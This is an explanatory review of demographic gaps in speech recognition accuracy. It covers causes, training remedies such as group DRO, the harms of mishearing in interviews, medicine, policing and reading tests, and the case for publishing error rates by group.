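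If someone says "talkin'", the surrounding words usually make it clear that the word is "talking". But if someone drops the last sound of "walked" in "they walked home", the result sounds like "they walk home", which is also grammatical, so a language model can't always determine which one the speaker meant.

Mojarad and Tang's result for sentences such as "she happy" suggests that grammar matters too. A recogniser trained mostly on standard English may insert the missing verb, and more recordings of unusual vowels wouldn't fix that. Developers would need transcripts that preserve the dialect's grammar.

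Researchers have tried three ways of dealing with unfamiliar pronunciation inside the recogniser:

- **Teaching it to identify accents.** The results vary, according to Lin and colleagues. Chitkara and colleagues trained a Spanish recogniser to name the speaker's accent as well as transcribe the speech. With one design, the accent that had been recognised worst improved most, but with another, error rates rose for every accent.
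- **Removing information about accent.** Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Parekh (2026) that removed part of this information from a finished recogniser. The overall error rate rose and the gap between accents widened, because the recogniser needed some of the same information to identify words.
- **Adjusting the sound.** Vocal tract length normalisation stretches or compresses the frequencies in a recording to compensate for the size of the speaker's vocal tract. Patel and colleagues cite evidence that this can reduce the gap between children and adults, although it can't correct a different vowel system or a missing syllable.

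### Model design

Recognisers built on a large language model have to compress the audio before passing it to the model, because each second of speech produces far more measurements than words. Ginjala and colleagues argue that strong compression loses details of pronunciation that matter for accents. They base this mainly on three recognisers of roughly similar size.

| Recogniser | Compression | Max/min ratio, accents | Max/min ratio, ethnic groups |
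|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | low | 1.82 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | medium | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | high | 3.30 | 2.53 |

The accent ratios rise with compression, but the ethnic ratios do not. Granite-Speech's accent ratio is high partly because its error rate on Canadian accents was only 3.1%. Its error rate on its worst accent was 10.4%, compared with 8.0% for the other two models. A smaller version of Qwen3-ASR with the same low compression had a ratio of 2.72, well above Canary-Qwen's.

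The three recognisers also learned from different recordings, as Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge, so training data may explain the pattern. A better test would be to take recognisers that differ only in their level of compression and train them on the same recordings. Other evidence also suggests that compression matters. When the researchers blanked out 30% of the audio, repetition loops made up about half of the words the Granite-Speech models inserted, but only 3% of those Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted.

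Shrinking a model to fit on a phone can also affect groups differently. Lin and colleagues cite work by Hutiri and colleagues showing that removing more than half of the internal connections in a model that listens for spoken keywords could sharply widen the gap between women and men. Other speech models became less biased when shrunk, so developers need to test each compressed version.

Some problems come from software around the recogniser. A voice assistant usually treats a pause of a certain length as the end of speech. People who stutter or have dementia may pause that long in the middle of a sentence, so the assistant cuts them off. Waiting longer would help them but make the assistant slower for everyone, unless users could change the setting themselves.

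A language model can correct the finished transcript without any change to the recogniser, but this can widen the gap between groups. In a 2025 study of conversations between children and adults, Xu and colleagues found that such corrections reduced errors more for the adults than for the children. Lin and colleagues describe a test by Hernandez and colleagues on a new collection of dysarthric speech, in which a fine-tuned corrector nearly doubled the error rate because it changed words that were already right. Giving the corrector the recogniser's confidence score for each word prevented this.

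### Microphones and noise

Groups can also differ in how and where people record themselves. If people with little money tend to use cheap phones in echoing rooms, their error rates will be higher even if the recogniser handles their accents well. Lin and colleagues warn that a recogniser may then learn to associate poor sound with a group of speakers. Some equipment also affects voices differently. For example, telephone networks compress speech in ways that degrade women's voices more than men's.

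Removing noise from recordings can help, but it can also distort speech, and the distortion harms some speakers' recordings more than others'. The DENOASR system therefore removes noise only from recordings it estimates are hard to understand. Lin and colleagues report that this narrowed the gap between women and men but slightly reduced overall accuracy.

Developers who misjudge the cause may choose the wrong remedy. For example, training Parakeet on children's speech hardly reduced its errors in noisy classrooms. More recordings of children would probably have helped little there unless they had similar noise.

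### Training that favours the average

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how far the recogniser's predictions are from the correct transcript. With N recordings, it looks for the model settings θ that give

minimum over θ of (1/N) × (sum of the losses on all recordings)

An alternative called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks only at the group with the highest average loss, L<sub>g</sub>:

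minimum over θ of [maximum over groups g of L<sub>g</sub>(θ)]

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the speech and group B 10%. One recogniser has error rates of 5% for A and 30% for B, and another has 8% and 20%. Using error rates in place of losses, the averages are 7.5% and 9.2%, so ordinary training would select the first recogniser. Group DRO would select the second, because its worst group error rate is 20%, compared with 30% for the first.

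The training software gives each group a weight and raises that weight when the group's loss is high, so that the group's recordings count for more. This requires a group label for every training recording and assumes that a high loss means poor recognition, which is often false for speech.

*CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) explains why group DRO can weight groups poorly when recognisers use connectionist temporal classification. These recognisers' loss tends to be higher for longer recordings, even if the transcripts contain few errors. In one experiment, group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because its recordings were long, even though it was among the best-recognised languages. One group's weight can grow until training almost ignores the others.

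Their method, CTC-DRO, makes two changes. It compares groups on batches of recordings with roughly the same total length, and it slows the growth of weights that are already large. If q<sub>g</sub> is a group's weight, the new weight is proportional to

q<sub>g</sub> × exp(η × L<sub>g</sub> / (q<sub>g</sub> + α))

where η controls the size of each change and α the amount of smoothing. A group with a high loss still gains weight, but a large q<sub>g</sub> in the denominator reduces the gain. All weights are then rescaled so that they add up to 1.

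Bartelds and colleagues compared the methods in 14 settings, using character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words. Group DRO raised the error rate for the worst-recognised language in seven settings and the average error rate in all 14. CTC-DRO lowered the error rate for the worst-recognised language in all 14. In the best case, that rate fell by 47.1%, from 97.2% to 51.4%. The average also improved in 13 settings, so the gain generally did not make recognition worse for the other languages.

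These groups were languages, though, and some had only an hour of training speech each. Accents of one language differ less from each other than languages do, so a method that works for Japanese and Spanish may not work for Scottish and Indian English.

Swain and colleagues tested group DRO on accents. They also tested a combined method that adds up four terms:

total loss = average loss + worst-group loss + 0.06 × overconfidence penalty + 0.01 × consistency penalty

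The consistency penalty discourages the recogniser from relying on patterns that hold only for some groups. Each table cell gives the mean error rate over the 26 accents, followed by the gap in percentage points between the accents with the lowest and highest error rates.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 67.8% / 120.5 | 32.9% / 39.4 | 38.3% / 41.9 | 30.3% / 45.1 |
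| Whisper medium | 61.1% / 92.6 | 31.8% / 47.6 | 38.2% / 48.3 | 28.2% / 35.3 |
| Whisper large | 58.3% / 114.0 | 26.7% / 30.1 | 33.3% / 37.6 | 24.1% / 30.8 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 67.2% / 42.5 | 40.5% / 50.8 | 26.8% / 38.2 | 29.0% / 29.0 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 65.3% / 52.7 | 29.4% / 43.3 | 28.1% / 36.0 | 27.1% / 37.6 |

In tests by Swain and colleagues, training with Group DRO alone gave a higher mean error rate than ordinary fine-tuning for all five sizes of Whisper, and it narrowed the gap for only one of them. It worked better for both versions of SeamlessM4T. The Whisper results contradict the paper's conclusion that training for fairness consistently lowers the mean error rate compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

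The combined method lowered the mean error rate for all seven models but narrowed the gap for only three. For Whisper large, ordinary fine-tuning cut the mean error rate by 31.6 points, and the combined method cut it by another 2.6 but left the gap about the same. The combined method improved recognition of every accent with Whisper, but not of Urdu or Indian English with SeamlessM4T.

### Remedies without demographic labels

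Companies often don't know their users' ethnicity or first language, and many people would rather not tell them. Software can instead group recordings by how they sound.

Dheram and colleagues summarised each Alexa user's voice as a list of numbers, sorted the users into 50 clusters, and selected the 10% of clusters in which the recogniser was least confident. The error rate in these clusters was 65% higher than in the rest, whereas the gap based on postal areas was 41.7% with the same type of recogniser. These clusters covered about 10% of users, while the postal areas covered 0.8%. But the researchers didn't know what the people in these clusters had in common, and they tested their remedies only on the postal areas.

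To train a recogniser, Meta cut public Facebook videos into ten-second pieces and grouped similar pieces into clusters. During training, the recogniser received each piece's cluster number along with the sound, but the software sometimes replaced the number with "unknown". In use, the cluster input is always "unknown", so nobody has to classify the speaker's voice.

Recognition improved for every group Meta measured on two collections separate from the training videos. It improved by about 10% overall, with the largest gains for accents. Among age groups, people aged 66 to 85 gained most, although Meta had collected no extra speech from them. An equal 10% fall in errors for everyone would leave the ratio between groups unchanged, so the larger gains for accents are better evidence that this method narrows gaps.

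This approach meets all three conditions better than most, because no measured group lost accuracy, the gains appeared on new collections, and training needed no labels. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from the company that developed the method.

Other methods that don't use demographic labels have helped some groups at the expense of others. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026) concerns wake words, the phrases that activate a voice assistant. One method mixed the frequency characteristics of different recordings during training so that the software would rely less on any one kind of voice. It narrowed the gaps between ages and between accents but widened the gap between women and men, which was tiny at first (scores of 0.983 for women and 0.986 for men, where 1 is perfect). Developers can train such a system without demographic labels, but they need them in the test set to notice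 a side effect like this.

### Speech unlike any group's

Remedies aimed at a group may do little for someone whose speech differs greatly from other people's. Recognisers trained on disordered speech help many such speakers, but the results vary widely. dys-asr trained the corrected version of its model on 621 hours of speech from 875 people and tested it on 124 others. Error rates for individual speakers ranged from 1.24% to 71.50%, with 65 people below 10% and 12 above 30%.

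| Condition | People tested | Mean of speakers' error rates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 35 | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| ALS (a disease of the nerves that control muscles) | 29 | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Stroke | 12 | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Cerebral palsy | 28 | 20.4% | 17.0% |
| Down syndrome | 20 | 21.6% | 16.3% |

People with Parkinson's disease were the largest group in training, with 311 speakers. People with ALS and people with cerebral palsy had 167 speakers each but very different error rates, so the number of training speakers is not the only cause of the gaps. Severity probably matters as well. dys-asr gives no results for people without speech disorders, and the model may have become worse for them.

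Training a recogniser on severe dysarthria can make it less accurate for people with milder dysarthria. Lin and colleagues report that Hsieh and Wu saw this in the later stages of fine-tuning a recogniser, first on typical speech and then on dysarthric speech that became progressively harder to understand. Hsieh and Wu solved the problem by keeping a copy of the recogniser from every stage and combining their outputs, which takes more computing.

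Another option is to adapt the recogniser to one person. Other users can keep the original model, and the adaptation needs neither a demographic label nor a complete new model. Lin and colleagues cite research by Tomanek and colleagues in which adjusting less than 0.5% of a recogniser's parameters worked almost as well as full fine-tuning for people with atypical or accented speech.

Personalisation requires recordings from the user, usually with transcripts, and recording can be exhausting for someone with a speech disorder. It also doesn't always make recognition accurate. Even the recognisers fine-tuned on one severely dysarthric Dutch speaker had error rates above 23%.

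A newer technique, activation steering, shifts the recogniser's internal calculations while it transcribes, without changing its parameters. Lin and colleagues review a study by Sun and colleagues in which a shift based on the difference between standard and accented English consistently reduced errors. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) describes how to calculate such a shift from recordings of one person or of people with similar voices. A shift calculated from one person's recordings should in principle fit that person best, but with only a few recordings it may reflect the sentences they said more than their way of speaking.

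Some methods adapt to a speaker's voice during use, without transcripts. Lin and colleagues report that when Shi and colleagues tried this with children, error rates fell slightly overall but rose for some children. A service that adapts automatically could therefore make recognition worse for a particular child without anyone noticing.

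## What do recognition errors cost the people who are misheard?

Researchers have found that people whom speech recognisers often mishear describe frustration and embarrassment, and that viewers think less of a speaker whose subtitles are full of errors. They have also measured errors that could do more serious harm in schools, hiring, medicine and police work, but they have rarely traced an error to a misjudged pupil, a lost job or a wrong diagnosis.

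### Everyday use

People whom a voice assistant keeps mishearing can repeat the request, speak differently or give up. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) summarises several studies of how Black Americans cope with these errors. Harrington and colleagues found that older Black adults had trouble getting health information from a Google Home speaker and changed how they spoke for it. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of adjustment "invisible labor". Wenzel and colleagues found that recognition errors left Black speakers more self-conscious than white speakers, and with lower self-esteem. The same error can therefore hurt one person more than another, so equal error rates would not guarantee equal harm.

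These reactions may also hide the problem from developers. If people speak unusually carefully to a device, the recordings contain speech that is easier to recognize than what they would use with a friend. If they give up on the device, they are missing from the recordings. A company that tests only on recordings from its current users would then underestimate how badly its product works for these people.

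### Errors that other people read

Mistakes in live captions are visible to an audience, unlike most mistakes a voice assistant makes. Kadoma and colleagues cite interviews in which non-native English speakers worried that faulty captions at academic conferences would make them seem less competent.

Their own experiment suggests the worry is justified. They took one-minute clips from talks by four Indian entrepreneurs and used AI to give each speaker either an Indian or an American accent. Each of 207 viewers in the United States watched one clip with accurate subtitles and another with faulty ones, then rated the speaker and the content out of 5.

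| Rating | Accent | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Speaker | American | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Content | Indian | 4.21 | 3.87 |
| Content | American | 4.26 | 3.80 |

Viewers found the speakers less clear and less knowledgeable when the subtitles were wrong, even though the speakers had said the same things. Accent made no significant difference. But if faulty subtitles harm all speakers to a similar degree, those whose speech produces more errors will be harmed more often.

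The lack of an accent effect is weak evidence, because the "American" voices were layered over Indian-accented speech and may not have sounded fully American. The size of the drop may not be typical, because the faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, the least accurate of seven services on these clips (average WER 31%), and the researchers used the worse of its two transcripts for each video. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues found that subtitle errors did not affect how people judged the speaker, but it compared different speakers, so differences in their appearance and delivery may have masked an effect.

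### Job interviews and speaking tests

The most detailed account of recognition errors at work comes from a woman identified as D.K., who is Deaf and Pawnee and speaks English with a deaf accent. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint on her behalf with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The complaint concerns her employer, the tax-software company Intuit, and HireVue, which sells a platform for recorded video interviews.

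According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), Intuit's own software measured how closely employees followed a script when they spoke to customers. The software didn't recognise all of D.K.'s words, so it reported departures from the script that she hadn't made. Supervisors told her that nothing could be done, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat, although customers had rated her well. She still received a bonus every year, so she apparently lost no pay.

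In 2024, D.K. applied for a promotion at Intuit and had to take a HireVue interview. The complaint argues that the platform probably transcribed her answers badly and then scored the faulty transcripts. Intuit rejected her, and an email later advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive told the trade publication HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". If so, automated scoring of a bad transcript can't explain the rejection. The complaint includes no transcript or score from the interview. It relies on research about other recognisers and on the email, which D.K. believed to be automated because of its return address and generic wording.

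The earlier episode with the call-monitoring software is the clearer example of harm from mishearing, and HireVue's reply doesn't affect it, though it too remains an allegation. The reply also doesn't answer the complaint's account of the interview captions. According to the complaint, D.K. asked for a human captioner so that she could follow the interview questions. Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles, but she couldn't find how and relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words. Recognition errors can therefore harm the person reading the transcript as well as the person speaking.

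The legal organisation Public Justice lists no ruling or settlement on its page about *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and none appears to have become public by December 2026. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate another vendor, Criteria Corporation. The complaint is mainly about a test in which applicants interpret facial expressions, but the ACLU also warns that Criteria's AI video interviews may work less well for people with accents and for Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers.

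Automated speaking tests carry a similar risk. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* reports that the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with English learners' first language, while human experts understood the groups about equally well. A test built on such a recogniser could give a lower mark to someone an examiner would understand easily. However, the study tested voice assistants rather than exams, and one of its sets of recordings has only 12 speakers.

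### Biased judgement without mishearing

Software can also treat a speaker unfairly after getting every word right. For example, it might correctly transcribe the same answer from two applicants but score one lower because of how they sound. Better recognition won't help in that case. If the recogniser instead writes "I left the team" when an applicant says "I led the team", even an impartial judge would mark the transcript down, and correcting it would solve the problem.

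In November 2026, a University of Washington study found that AI models gave different scores to the same script when it was spoken in different accents. Many newer models take in sound directly, without first converting it to text, so they can respond to a speaker's accent or pitch as well as to the words. Measuring WER would not reveal this.

Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, tested eight such models on 1,370 recordings in which women and men said the same things. The models had to pick the better description of each speaker from pairs such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most biased model, the odds of picking the job stereotyped as male were about 1.9 times as high for men's voices as for women's. When it got the same words as text with a typically male or female name, the ratio was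 about 1.3. Three of the models showed no significant bias. Models that were better at telling women's voices from men's tended to be more biased, so the problem may grow as models improve at understanding sound.

Results are milder on more realistic tasks than when a model is forced to describe a stranger from a few seconds of everyday speech. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' answers shifted with the speaker's accent. On recordings of 24 non-native speakers, the average shift was 8.25 when the models gave advice but only 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that three models gave to speakers with six English accents. When another model ranked the answers, no accent did significantly better or worse than Mainstream US English. But one of the three, LFM2-Audio, gave its least helpful answers to speakers with Eastern European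 accents. The models were equally polite to everyone, so someone who received worse advice would have little reason to suspect it.

Some people may avoid a voice system, however accurate its recognition, if it infers attributes such as gender or ethnicity and uses them to shape its answers. Holtermann and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, and 43.6% said they would avoid such a system, though 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them.

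### Medicine and policing

Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) warns that recognition errors can end up in clinical records, because some doctors now use software that listens during appointments. Error rates can be high, such as the 59% average for home-care nurses and their patients. A clinician who reads the resulting note may catch the mistakes, in which case the main loss is time. Such error rates are a good reason to check medical transcripts, but they are not evidence that a patient has been harmed.

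The evidence on policing is similar. Police forces can use recognisers to search body-worn camera recordings, dictate reports and prepare court transcripts. *FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 recognisers on more than 300 hours of speech from over 2,300 people. Most of the researchers worked for Axon, which makes body-worn cameras. Participants read out suspects' rights, dictated police reports, described accidents and acted out conversations between officers and civilians, some of them outdoors in noisy places.

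Error rates differed significantly less between groups for some recognisers than for others, and noise increased errors more for some groups than for others. Police often record people in the street, so a test in a quiet room could miss a gap between groups that appears on patrol. However, all the participants were native English speakers and none were frightened, drunk or injured, so the study leaves out many of the people and situations for which police transcripts are likely to be worst.

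Wang and colleagues measured errors but not their effects on investigations or trials. A single wrong word could turn a denial into a confession, for example if a suspect says "I didn't take it" and the transcript reads "I did take it". Anyone who plays the recording can correct this, so the danger is greatest when people rely on the transcript alone.

### Reading tests

A recogniser can have a low error rate and still be nearly useless for some tasks. The best-studied example is automated reading assessment. A child reads a known text aloud, a recogniser transcribes the speech, and software reports a reading mistake wherever the transcript differs from the text. This works only if the recogniser writes what the child said. If it writes the printed word instead, as with "schrapen", the software misses the mistake.

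*Reading Miscue Detection in Primary School through Automatic Speech Recognition* (Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested four recognisers on speech from 71 Dutch pupils aged 6 to 13.

| Recogniser | WER | Mistakes reported per real mistake | Share of real mistakes found | Share of reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 9.8% | 0.58 | 31% | 54% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 13.2% | 1.85 | 80% | 43% |
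| XLSR large | 17.6% | 2.14 | 70% | 33% |
| MMS | 21.0% | 1.87 | 32% | 17% |

Whisper had the lowest WER but missed the most mistakes. For every 100 mistakes the children made, it caught about 31 and raised about 27 false alarms. Wav2vec 2.0 caught about 80 but raised about 105 false alarms.

Whisper seldom replaced a misread word with the right one. Its errors on misread words and word fragments included 24 such corrections and 202 omissions. Most of the reading mistakes in these recordings were extra words or sounds, often from false starts. When a child says "the ho– the horse", Whisper tends to write "the horse", which matches the page.

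Leaving out false starts is sometimes acceptable. Dutch reading tests, for example, don't count them as mistakes if the child then reads the word correctly. When Gao and colleagues applied that rule, Whisper detected 53% of the mistakes, and 52% of the mistakes it reported were real. wav2vec 2.0 detected 83%, but only 29% of the mistakes it reported were real. A teacher who listens to every flagged word might prefer wav2vec 2.0 because it misses fewer mistakes. But an app that used it to correct children directly would often tell them they had misread a word they had read correctly.

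Researchers at Apple have since shown that WER is a poor measure of performance on this task. *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (Dietz Smith, Yee and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 367 children aged 5 to 9. As a baseline, the researchers submitted the book's text as the transcript, without using the audio. The table compares this baseline with a medium-sized Whisper model. The last column gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the software finds most of the misread words and raises few false alarms.

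| Method | WER | Misread words found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the book | 6.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Whisper, unchanged | 9.7% | 89% | 0.11 |
| Whisper, given the book's text | 7.9% | 52% | 0.39 |
| Whisper, fine-tuned | 8.9% | 74% | 0.42 |
| Whisper, fine-tuned and given the text | 4.0% | 51% | 0.55 |

When children read a book aloud, using the book's text as the transcript gives a lower word error rate (WER) than unmodified Whisper because the children read most words correctly, but it misses every reading mistake. Among adults with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, using the text they were reading as the transcript gave a WER of 4.9%, lower than any recogniser in the study.

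Fine-tuning Whisper and giving it the text the child was reading produced the best balance between catching misread words and avoiding false alarms, but it still missed about half of the misread words. Ordinary fine-tuning caught almost three quarters of them but raised more false alarms. Having the text probably helps a recogniser with unclear speech but also makes it more likely to write the printed word when the child has said a different one.

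*Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) describes a method that made Whisper more likely to keep children's reading mistakes, especially extra words. The researchers gave Whisper an unrelated text full of reading mistakes as an example of what to write, then had a language model refine the results. Using the text the child was reading instead, with mistakes added, helped to detect misread words but made it much harder to detect skipped ones.

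None of these studies followed what happened to the pupils. A child who needs help may go unnoticed, and a competent reader whose accent the software misrecognizes may get unnecessary lessons.

### Does word error rate track harm?

A very high WER is a good warning, since a transcript with three quarters of its words wrong is of little use. WER is a much poorer guide to choosing between recognisers with similar error rates, because some words matter far more than others.

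*Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test that scores those words separately. Its 300 workplace recordings contain 1,482 values that have to be exactly right, such as email addresses, account numbers, dates and sums of money. A language model judges whether each value can be recovered from the transcript.

Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER of about 10% on these recordings. But Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and lost about 188, while Parakeet preserved 78.81% and lost about 314. Each recording contains five values on average. If losses were independent, all five would survive in about 51% of recordings with Whisper and 30% with Parakeet. The real shares are probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings. Even so, a customer who has to give a name, an address and an account number would notice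 the difference.

Whisper does well on this test and badly at spotting reading mistakes, so neither result shows how good it is in general. A bank should count wrong account numbers, and a school should count missed reading mistakes. These counts would be more useful for judging fairness if developers broke them down by speaker. The published Voice Code Bench scores cover all speakers together, so the 314 values that Parakeet lost could be spread evenly among them or come mostly from a few people whose account numbers it almost never gets right.

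## Why report error rates by group as well as overall?

An overall error rate can improve while recognition gets worse for a minority of users, because the overall rate mostly reflects whichever group supplied most of the words in the test. Error rates for each group show the decline. Most of the serious objections to publishing them are reasons to choose and present the figures carefully, not to leave them out.

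### An average with hidden weights

A pooled error rate is a weighted mean of the groups' error rates:

overall WER = (share of words from group 1 × WER of group 1) + (share of words from group 2 × WER of group 2) + …

The overall error rate weights each group by its share of the test set, regardless of how many of the software's users belong to that group or how much errors matter to them.

Suppose a developer compares an old model with a new one on a test set in which adults speak 95% of the words and children speak 5%.

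| Model | Adults | Children | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5% | 40% | 6.75% |
| New | 4% | 50% | 6.30% |

The new model has a lower overall error rate, but it makes a quarter more errors with children. With these weights, a one-percentage-point improvement for adults outweighs any rise of less than 19 points for children, so the children's rate could reach almost 59% and the overall rate would still improve. The gap between the groups is realistic, since Singh and colleagues cite error rates for reading aloud of below 2% for adults and about 40% for children.

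An average that gives each group equal weight doesn't depend on how much of the test set each group makes up, but it can still hide losses for some groups. Patel and colleagues trained one recogniser on Dutch adults' speech and another on the same recordings plus copies at 90% and 110% of the original speed. The mean error rate over five groups reading aloud fell from 40.0% to 38.6%, largely because the children's rate fell from 41.6% to 35.1%. The rate for non-native speakers rose, from 52.2% to 52.8% for teenagers and from 57.2% to 58.5% for adults. These rises are small and could be due to chance, and the second recogniser did slightly better on both groups when they were talking to a machine. Still, the average doesn't show that only native speakers gained in the reading task.

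### What group rates are useful for

In the example, the new model is the better choice only where adults speak more than about 91% of the words. In a classroom where children speak 60% of the words, the old model would have an error rate of 26% and the new one 31.6%. A school can estimate these rates by multiplying each group's error rate by its share of the words and adding the results, but only if the developer publishes both group rates as well as the overall rate. The school's actual error rates may differ because its rooms and microphones won't match those in the test.

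*Beyond Aggregate WER* (Kellert, Harish and colleagues, 2026) tested six transcription systems on seven sessions of online Spanish lessons, in which instructors spoke 72.3% of the words and English-speaking learners spoke the rest. Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe had the lowest overall error rate, at 15.59%, but its rate was 12.80% for instructors and 22.87% for learners. Someone studying the learners' Spanish would therefore get about 47% more errors than the overall rate suggests.

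The six systems ranked in the same order for instructors and learners, so a buyer using the overall rate would have chosen the right system. But the group rates showed that even the best system might not be good enough for assessing learners.

Breaking down an error rate can also help developers find its cause. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) describes recognisers for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. An early Kalenjin version had an overall error rate of 73.2%, with about 70% for scripted speech and 84% for unscripted speech. Some reference transcripts contained "cs", an annotation mark that nobody had spoken. Excluding the 68 affected recordings out of 2,557 lowered the overall rate only to 73.0%, so the marks explained very little of the error. The high rates for unscripted speech and long utterances pointed to gaps in the training speech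 and inconsistent transcripts. These results come from the developer's own tests, which influenced later training decisions, but this is less of a problem when the results are used to diagnose errors than when they are used to advertise the system.

A buyer's users often differ from the people in the test set. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* reports that quality varies widely across vendors and speakers, and warns that average accuracy can mislead anyone who relies on captions without a person to check them. In Kadoma and colleagues' test on four short talks by Indian entrepreneurs, the mean error rate ranged from 16.9% for Adobe's captions to 30.7% for Google Meet's. For an organisation with many Indian speakers, even this small comparison may be more relevant than a benchmark of American speech. But four talks are too few to settle the choice, and Adobe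 had the lowest error rate on only two of them.

Group error rates also help developers notice when a new version makes more errors for some speakers. Metzger and colleagues found that newer recognisers had higher error rates for some accents. If a group's rate has risen since the previous version, the developer can delay the release, warn the affected users or keep the old version available.

Finally, publishing error rates by group makes it easier to hold a company to account. D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue had to rely on research about other recognisers. An error rate for deaf speakers on HireVue's own platform would have been better evidence, whichever side it supported.

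### Where the idea comes from

Medicine and car safety faced the same problem earlier. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, recall that drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring companies to break down clinical trial results by characteristics such as age, race and gender. Crash testers began using dummies modelled on women only after studies of real side-on collisions showed that women had a higher risk of serious head injury.

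In AI, the best-known early example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made more errors with darker-skinned women than with all women or all darker-skinned people. Separate figures for gender and skin tone would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women, so the study reported results for intersectional subgroups, which are groups defined by more than one attribute.

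Gebru also worked with Mitchell and colleagues on the model cards proposal. A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. It describes what the model is for, how the developer tested it, and how well it works for different groups and intersectional subgroups, ideally with confidence intervals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card for a speech recognition model could compare word error rates across groups. They also recommend a second test set of people who may be harder for the model, such as children and the elderly, even when the intended users are a uniform workforce.

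Each version of a model needs its own results. One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" covers a program that scores online comments for "toxicity". The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated such terms much more equally.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) examines the choices behind disaggregated evaluations, which report results separately for each group. In its simplest example, a system is right about all 90 cases from group A and wrong about all 10 from group B, so it is useless to group B despite an overall accuracy of 90%.

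Developers or outsiders can do the testing. Developers know their systems and have more resources, but they often keep the results private. Outsiders are more credible but can usually study only a system's inputs and outputs. Outside pressure can work. Follow-up research found that the companies tested in *Gender Shades* had addressed the disparities it reported.

The guidance for model cards recommends reporting results by group but doesn't require it. *Position* (2026), a paper on generative models, proposes "Fairness Cards" that would require these results and date each evaluation so that readers can compare versions. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the original model card guidance predates today's general-purpose models and suits them poorly. The basic case for group rates still holds in speech recognition, where the task and the usual measure have changed much less.

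### Group labels are crude and sensitive

A single group label can cover people who speak very differently. Herron and colleagues point to a speech dataset from the loudspeaker maker Sonos, whose "Asian" dialect category includes speakers from South and East Asia. The error rate for that category is a poor guide to how well a recogniser works for someone from Chennai or Seoul.

Group labels can also harm the people they describe. Barocas and colleagues stress that race and gender are social categories, and that guessing them from appearance or behaviour can be wrong or demeaning. Recordings labelled by group could be misused. Collecting them makes extra work for people who are already disadvantaged, some of whom may not want the evaluation at all.

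A developer needs group labels only for the people in the test set. Those people can volunteer, describe themselves and be paid, as the participants in Meta's Casual Conversations were. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting people choose their own labels, or stating clearly that someone else assigned them. If members of a group decline to take part, the developer can state that the recogniser is untested for that group.

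Some useful groupings are also much less sensitive than ethnicity. For example, Kellert and colleagues compared instructors with learners, and Spanish speech with speech in English or a mixture of the two.

Group labels are crude, but that is a weak reason to publish only an overall rate, which puts everyone in a single group. Crude labels can still mislead people about the cause of a difference. In Fair-Speech, for example, men had about twice the error rate of women, but Herron and colleagues note that the men were also far more likely to be African American. A developer who saw only the gender figures might look for the problem in men's voices when the cause was partly dialect.

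### Some speech is hard for people too

If human listeners also struggle with a group's speech, that group's higher error rate may reflect the speech or the recording rather than a fault in the recogniser. Publishing the difference between groups without this context could make the software look worse than it is.

Human transcribers make more errors on some speech than on other speech. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) found that two people transcribing the same clips of US religious radio differed by 2.57%, calculated like a word error rate, and that the recogniser differed from the human transcripts by 5.14%.

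Ordinary conversation is harder to transcribe. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) cites a 2017 study in which people transcribing two sets of conversations had error rates of 5.9% and 11.3%. The recogniser's rates were almost the same, at 5.8% and 11%. Without the human figures, a reader might have blamed the recogniser for its higher error rate on the second set.

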